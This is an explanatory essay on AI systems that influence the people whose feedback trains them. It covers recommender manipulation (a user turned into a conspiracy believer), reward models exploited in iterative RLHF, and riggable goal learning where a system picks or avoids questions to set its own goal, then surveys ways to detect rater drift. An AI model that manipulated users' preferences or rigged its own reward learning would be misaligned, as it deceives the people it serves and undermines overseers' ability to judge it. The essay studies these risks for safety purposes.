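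In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out not wanting them and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he rates every later exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, then showing him conspiracies at every one of H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

The system loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two, and profits from the third step onward, earning 800 over ten. A designer who assumed that Bob's preferences were fixed would record the system as serving him better and better. Each step did satisfy the preferences he had at the time, but he would have refused at the start if asked.

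### Why looking further ahead can help or harm

Carroll and colleagues find that the length of a system's planning horizon affects its incentive to influence people in three ways, and not all of them favor a short horizon. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps to carry out. It also gives the system more time to make up for any reward it loses at first, as with Bob. They prove for a simple class of cases that if changing the person permanently raises the average reward per step, the change increases total reward over a long enough horizon. An initial loss only lengthens the horizon needed. If converting Bob lost 1,000 in reward and then gained 10 per step, the gains would exceed the loss after 100 further steps.

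But a longer horizon can also make a system account for the harm its influence does. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users less trusting later. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, because it ignores the loss of trust that would lead a system with a longer horizon to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

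Foresight also helps in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), which studies a loop that does not require the raters to change. A language model's answers become the data for the next reward model, so the language model influences how it will be scored later. Ordinary training ignores this influence. The language model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the mistake. This is one way the simple model's error b could keep pointing in the same direction.

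Their remedy is to add the missing effect to the training objective. For an answer y with predicted reward r(y) and true value U(y), the correction is proportional to

−(r(y) − U(y)).

One correction to ordinary training lowers the scores of answers that the reward model overrates, since raters' judgments should bring those scores down at the next retraining. In a test on a small language model, the correction produced a better answer than ordinary training in 440 of 696 decided comparisons. That version required access to the true preferences. A practical version, which estimates the reward model's error from the latest change in its scores, won 242 of 443 decided comparisons, and another 374 were ties.

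Gauthier and colleagues can rely on foresight because the true values don't change. In their test, a frozen language model stood in for the human raters, so its preferences could not drift. Bob's judgment does change, and optimizing with foresight then favors changing it. The correction would also fail if raters came to share the reward model's mistake. As U(y) rose to r(y), the correction would shrink to zero, even though the answers had not improved.

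### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

Since no horizon removes the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that specify which of a person's changing reward functions should be used to evaluate the system. The table shows how they apply to Bob over three steps, starting before he has seen any conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Best action for Bob | Main weakness |
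|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Show conspiracies | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Show conspiracies | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing | Locks in his first view, sound or not |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on helping him improve on that |
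| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the system may not alter how he changes | Do nothing | May forbid almost everything |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, for one step only | Do nothing | Misses delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob he could become, each of which must find the system no worse than inaction | Do nothing | Inaction may be the only option left |

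The initial-reward objective works well here only because Bob starts from a sensible position. If he were already a believer, it would keep him one, and lead him back if he began to have doubts. It could also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that judged everything by that original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

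Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people would object to or restricts the system so much that it can hardly act. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to accept some of both problems. Designers can't settle this trade-off with mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe a harmful change or a welcome one. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with a difficult course that a student first hates and later values, many people would want the system to go ahead.

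In Go, winning is the privileged reward function. AlphaGo would not have shown players the early 3-3 invasion if its objective had been to satisfy their initial standards. Chatbot raters have no agreed equivalent of winning, and it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot when someone has just asked it a question.

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer therefore gets credit for flattering or misleading the rater before she scores it. But they also list RLHF as an example of the myopic objective. The two descriptions can both be right, because training rewards an answer for winning the rater over while she reads it, but not for changing how she will judge the next one. On this reading, a shift in her standards over months is normally a side effect.

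*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used systems built around fixed values could keep a society holding views it would otherwise have abandoned. This is the initial-reward problem on a larger scale, and a reward model trained mostly on old labels could contribute to it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers include the way people's judgments develop among their goals. This approach does not assume that preferences are fixed, but designers would still have to say which developments are good.

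### Learning processes that a system can rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask what goes wrong when a system learns its goal while pursuing it. Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*. If the child instead knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and the process is *riggable*. A child who maximizes reward asks the mother even if doing so carries a 1-point penalty, since 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet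 by either the banker's or the doctor's standard, asking the father would have scored one point higher.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the system's behavior can't change the average of the reward functions it might end up with. An unriggable process can still give the system a reason to manipulate its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can switch the two goals so that it will want the other side to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program benefits from the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

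A system can also raise its own score by not asking. In one simulation, both parents would say "doctor", and the system can predict this. But until it asks, it treats each career as equally likely to be the right one, so it goes straight for the money and credits itself with 4.9 points (half of 10, minus a small penalty for moving). By the standard it would have learned from either parent, it earned −0.1 and could have earned 0.9. The equivalent for a chatbot would be avoiding the kinds of answer that raters might correct.

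Repeated RLHF is riggable in principle, since the answers that raters read can affect the standard they later teach the reward model. But a system won't necessarily rig it, because the reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains, so training doesn't reward the language model for influencing the next reward model. The danger arises when training rewards the language model for its ratings across several rounds of feedback.

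Armstrong and colleagues propose a general fix, which they explain with a sealed envelope. If a system is told to maximize whatever reward function someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write its own. The fix is to tell it to maximize what someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the system on, which nothing it does can change. For raters, the equivalent target is exogenous feedback, which nobody can collect from people who have already learned their standards from the system. Aiming for it would also discard real learning, such as what the rater found out about bleach.

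The repair works best when designers can decide in advance how the system should learn its goal. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who collect fresh ratings after every update use such a process so that they can correct the system's mistakes.

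## Ways to collect feedback when raters' standards shift

When raters' standards shift, a developer who keeps collecting feedback can either hold raters to the original standard or train the model on the new one. Either choice can be a mistake, and the developer can't tell which one is from the ratings alone.

### Fixed or moving standards

If a developer had hired Go professionals in 2015 to rate a program's moves and required them to keep using that year's theory, the raters would have kept marking down the early 3-3 invasion long after other professionals had accepted it. The program would have learned to avoid a good move, and the raters would have been satisfied with its play.

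There is still a strong case for a fixed standard. The old standard may be worse than the new one, but the AI being evaluated had no part in forming it, so it can expose the AI's errors. Once raters have picked up the AI's habits, their approval is no longer good evidence that those habits are desirable. A fixed standard also lets developers compare models, whereas if raters change along with the model, a rise in approval may only mean that they have become easier to please. A developer who keeps the old standard can adopt the new one later, but raters who have changed may be unable to judge as they did before.

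The best argument for letting raters' standards change is that people get better at judging with practice. A rater who has learned that bleach ruins colored cloth shouldn't have to ignore it. Raters often can't set a complete standard at the start anyway, because people work out some of their criteria only when they see outputs, as Shankar and colleagues found. The system's users change their minds too, and a model held to old judgments would keep giving them what they no longer want.

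*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much raters can change in a month. In the study, 25 people used a list of 20 techniques, such as flattery, to label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch. On average, people kept only 65% of their original technique labels. They often replaced a vague label with a more specific one. The ten experts, who were psychologists and communication specialists, came to agree with each other slightly more, while the 15 non-experts did not.

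The later labels also seemed more useful for training. When the team gave a language model 30 labeled examples and had it label the remaining dialogues, its overlap with the annotators' labels was 0.536 with the later examples and 0.521 with the earlier ones. But the annotators had labeled the remaining dialogues after the first round and a question-and-answer session, so the later examples may have worked better just because they came from the same settled habits, and either learning or conformity would produce this result.

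In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier moral preference, the later one, some combination or neither. They say it depends on why the preference changed. A change should count if it came from new values or further reflection, but not if it came from tiredness or inattention. A developer therefore needs ways to find out why raters' standards changed before choosing which standard to use.

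| Method | What it can reveal | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat old items | Whether the same people still give the same verdicts | Real data from exam scoring and short annotation studies |
| Compare with new recruits | Whether rating work changed the experienced raters | Proposed; real data only on how newcomers differ |
| Record a judgment before showing the AI's | Deference to the AI | Laboratory experiments |
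| Date labels and model change | How preferences in the data move over time | Simulated changes only |
| Ask for reasons | Why a verdict changed | Interviews after one annotation project |
| Use outside checks | Whether changed verdicts are more accurate | Established for games and proofs, but not used in the rater studies |

### Rating the same items again

The simplest method is to include a small set of old answer pairs in every round. The answers stay the same, so a consistent change in the verdicts has to come from the raters or their instructions. The usual test of a reward model, which measures how well it predicts held-out labels, can't reveal such a change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same raters, they contain the same shift.

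Exam boards have long used repeated items. NAEP, the US national school assessment, uses students' answers from earlier years to qualify its scorers and to check that scoring stays consistent. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a stricter version, in which scoring programs slip expert-scored answers in among the new ones and may retrain or dismiss scorers who disagree with the experts. The experts' scores serve as a fixed standard, so the method works only as well as those scores.

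Scoring programs have good reason to check for drift in their raters' standards. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) found that essay scorers drifted toward the average severity over five successive periods, while supervisors passed on feedback about their scoring.

Keswani's team used repeated items to study moral judgments. 404 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and the team shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the pairs harder to recognize. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Repeating a pair within a session shows how much a person's answers vary before their standard has had time to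 change.

Without that baseline, the choice of items can make a rater's standards seem to shift when they haven't. Suppose a rater has a 70% chance of choosing A on each of 100 pairs, and this never changes. The developer repeats only the 70 pairs on which she chose A. She will choose A on about 49 of them the second time, so her rate of choosing A on those pairs will seem to have fallen from 100% to 70%.

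*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) analyzes the same problem in exams. A board's choice of old answers alone can make scorers look stricter, more lenient or unchanged on the usual statistics. The paper proposes scoring the answers a second time during the original scoring period and comparing those second scores with the later ones, separately for each original score. In its simulations, only this comparison worked. In the example, the rater would judge the 70 pairs again in the first week. If she chose A on 49 of them in that second round and on 49 a year later, the comparison would show no change in her standard.

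Even well-chosen items can miss a real shift. Raters may remember an item or repeat an old verdict to be consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This suggests that raters made few careless errors, but the result would be the same if everyone had moved one point in the same direction. Old pairs also become less relevant as models improve, so raters might judge them as before while applying a new standard to current answers.

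Shvets compared an expert reader with three families of language models and suggests that suspiciously stable labels may have come from a model. A rater who secretly pasted every pair into the same chatbot could look like the most reliable rater on the project.

Repeated items also cost money and may bore raters. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that retesting can increase carelessness and lead tired annotators to relax their standards. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small repeated subset would be informative, but nobody knows how small it can be. One repetition is probably too few to establish a trend. In one of the repeated annotation tasks examined in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), the reliability score differed by 0.21 between the first and fourth rounds.

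### Comparing experienced raters with new ones

Giving experienced raters the same items again can show that their standards have changed, but not that their work changed them. Their friends and neighbors may have changed in the same way. Comparing experienced raters with new recruits helps to separate the effect of the work from a wider change.

In this invented example, raters label a set of answer pairs in their first week and judge them again soon afterward. A group of new recruits judges the same pairs. A year later, the original raters and a fresh group of recruits judge those pairs too. The table shows how often each group agrees with the original labels.

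| | At the start | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced raters | 82% | 70% | −12 points |
| New recruits | 81% | 79% | −2 points |

The recruits' 2-point fall estimates what changed for everyone, such as the instructions or public taste. Subtracting it from the experienced raters' change gives

−12 − (−2) = −10 points.

If the groups are otherwise comparable, rating work accounts for a 10-point fall in agreement. If each percentage were based on 400 independent judgments, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 points.

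Experienced raters have been exposed to the model, but they have also graded thousands of answers, talked to colleagues and perhaps become tired of the job. To isolate the model's effect, the developer would need another group to do the same work on answers from a different source, such as human writers.

Agreement rates also don't show how the raters' judgments changed. The experienced raters' agreement would fall from 82% to 70% if they began guessing on 37.5% of the pairs, or if they firmly reversed their preferences on about 19%. To distinguish these cases, the developer would also have to look at the direction of the changes. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that exact agreement can also mislead in rescoring studies because of how the items are selected. Using the same pairs for both groups on both dates removes much of that problem here.

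Most new recruits have probably used chatbots or read AI-written text before they apply, and some may have rated models for another company. The original labels may also reflect such exposure. If chatbots caused the recruits' 2-point fall, subtracting it removes a real effect of AI. The remaining 10 points therefore estimate what the job added, and the total influence of AI could be larger.

Hiring can also distort the comparison. If the developer follows NAEP's practice and accepts only recruits who match old labels, the recruits will stay close to those labels even if the public has changed, and the 10-point estimate will be too high. If recruits must instead match the experienced raters' current labels, they will start with the new standard, and the comparison will miss much of the shift. Raters who dislike the model's style may also quit, leaving a group that liked it all along, so the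 developer should compare the same people on both dates.

Results from a small group of recruits may reflect little more than one person's taste. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell from 62% among three experienced annotators to 39% in the next round, when a new annotator joined. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The experienced pair may have developed a shared standard, or the newcomer may have been unusually sensitive.

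### Recording a judgment before showing the AI's

Some rating tools show people a reward model's score or an AI-written critique. A developer can require raters to record their own verdict before they see the AI's evaluation, then let them revise it. Keeping both verdicts lets the developer see when raters defer to the AI. If a rater first scores an answer at 4 out of 10 and raises it to 7 after seeing the AI's score, the 4 is the better record of her own standard.

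A rater can record her judgment before seeing the AI's, but her standard may already have shifted. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people's answers moved toward the AI's bias even though they gave them before seeing its answers. Recording a judgment first prevents the AI's verdict on the current item from influencing the rater, but doesn't remove what she has learned from earlier ones. A developer could reduce this problem by never showing AI evaluations to some of the raters.

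The method is harder to apply when the exposure comes from the answers themselves, because raters have to read two answers to compare them. Raters could write down what a good answer needs before they read any, as Szymanski's experts did. But some of the requirements those experts added later were corrections that a developer would want to keep.

Shankar's team let participants grade at least five outputs before EvalGen suggested any criteria. One participant who skipped this step later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Grading first keeps the suggested criteria from influencing those early grades, but the outputs themselves can still influence them.

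### Dating labels and modeling change

If every label has a date, a developer can give old labels less weight instead of pooling them equally with new ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each answer's score can change over time. A label from time step t gets the weight

γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the value in several of their tests, a label loses half its weight about every 13.5 steps.

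In the earlier example of pooled labels, weighting all labels equally hid the raters' new preference for B. If labels from before exposure counted a quarter as much as later ones, the share choosing A would fall from 55% to 46%, and the reward model would rank B higher, as the current raters do.

Son's team tested the method on simulated changes, not on real raters who changed their minds. In some tests, one reward model supplied the earlier labels and a different one supplied the later labels. In others, survey opinions from the United States gradually gave way to those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. When many preferences changed shortly before the end of the record, models trained with old labels discounted predicted the newest preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than models trained the ordinary way. When nothing changed, the two did about equally well.

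The method also assumes that the newest preferences are the right target. Son and colleagues had outside causes of change in mind, such as new information or social trends. If raters have learned their new standard from the system, discounting older preferences removes the evidence of what they thought before and speeds up the feedback loop between raters and system. Keswani's team accepts such reweighting for legitimate changes but recommends noise-resistant methods for random ones. A developer can't tell from the dates alone which kind of change has occurred.

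Label dates are useful even to a developer who doesn't discount any labels. The developer could fit separate reward models to early and late labels and look for pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed, but not yet run, an audit that would also use dates to look for shifts.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring people's current preferences from a few recent choices, without retraining the reward model each time. It also uses response times, because choices alone don't always determine the underlying preferences. But people also get faster with practice. Markiewicz's annotators took an average of 6.56 minutes per dialogue in the first round and 5.86 when they repeated it, so a developer would have to avoid mistaking speed gained from practice for a stronger preference.

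### Asking raters to defend a changed verdict

Some participants in the kidney study based their choices on fewer and fewer patient characteristics. They may have been getting tired, or may have worked out what mattered most to them. Both explanations predict the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues argue for collecting participants' reasons as well.

When a rater changes her verdict on a pair of responses she has judged before, a developer could show her both verdicts and ask her to defend the change. If she says that response B warns about bleach and response A doesn't, someone can check whether the warning is correct. If she says that A looks unfinished, she has only described her new taste. The developer could then show her reason to people who have never worked with the system. If it persuades them, it at least appeals to something other than familiarity with the system.

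But people don't always know their reasons. After the annotation project, Markiewicz's team interviewed five of the annotators, who said they analyzed texts more deeply and drew clearer boundaries between techniques, but couldn't fully explain some of the changes they had noticed. A rater who can't explain a changed verdict may still be right, just as an experienced editor may hear that a sentence is clumsy before knowing why. A good reason doesn't prove that the rater has learned something, either, because articulate people can defend a habit they picked up by accident.

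Having to defend every change would also encourage raters to stick to their old answers, so the developer should ask about some unchanged verdicts too. None of these studies tested whether such explanations separate learning from conformity. Keswani's team asked participants who finished all five sessions to describe their overall strategy, but not to defend individual changes.

### Tasks with and without an outside check

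An outside check can show whether a change in verdicts is an improvement. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of cleaning instructions twice, a year apart, and someone tests both sets in each pair. She changes her verdict on 20 pairs. If 15 of her new verdicts favor the instructions that work better and five favor the worse ones, her accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points, and the developer should use her new verdicts on such questions. If the numbers are reversed, she has learned to prefer worse advice. In the worked model, even a weak check of this kind kept the drift within bounds.

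The result wouldn't show whether her new taste in tone or layout is better. A check can settle more for some tasks than for others.

| Task | Outside check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Go or chess | The result of the game | Whether the play was original or instructive |
| Formal proof | A program that verifies each step | Whether the theorem is interesting and says what people meant |
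| Software | Tests of what the program does | Whether the tests cover what users need, and whether the code is easy to read |
| Practical advice | What happens when people follow it | Which outcomes matter, and how much |
| Prose | Little beyond length and spelling | Almost everything else |
| Moral judgment | Only the facts behind the decision | Which facts should count |

Formal proof comes closest to a game, because a proof checker accepts or rejects an argument regardless of what mathematicians think of it. A system can't get a false proof accepted by changing their taste. But the checker tests only whether the proof is correct, not whether the result is worth knowing. If a developer trained a system on mathematicians' ratings of how interesting its theorems were, the theorems could influence those ratings by changing what mathematicians find interesting, even if every proof were valid.

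Some parts of a subjective task can be checked objectively. Participants in the EvalGen study doubted their own grades on criteria such as word count, which code can measure more reliably. Leaving such criteria to code frees raters to judge the rest, but a system trained mainly on what code can measure may neglect everything else. Ghafouri and colleagues note that human judgments still shape what people consider helpful or safe, even when developers train a model largely on verifiable answers.

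Exam scoring offers some evidence that judgments drift less when there is a right answer. NCES, the agency responsible for NAEP, expects scorers to agree almost perfectly on a simple two-point mathematics item. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring was relatively stable across test administrations. Scoring of short answers in English became slightly stricter, while essay scoring became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined drift changed students' final results by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company scores exams, so it may have an interest in reporting stable scoring. People who rate chatbots could also drift further because, unlike exam scorers, they regularly read answers from a system trained on their own ratings.

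The outcome of advice may come years later, and nobody sees what would have happened if the person had done something else. Even complete records would not be enough to check a moral judgment. A hospital can find out how many years of life a transplant added, but not whether those years should count for more than another patient's time on the waiting list.
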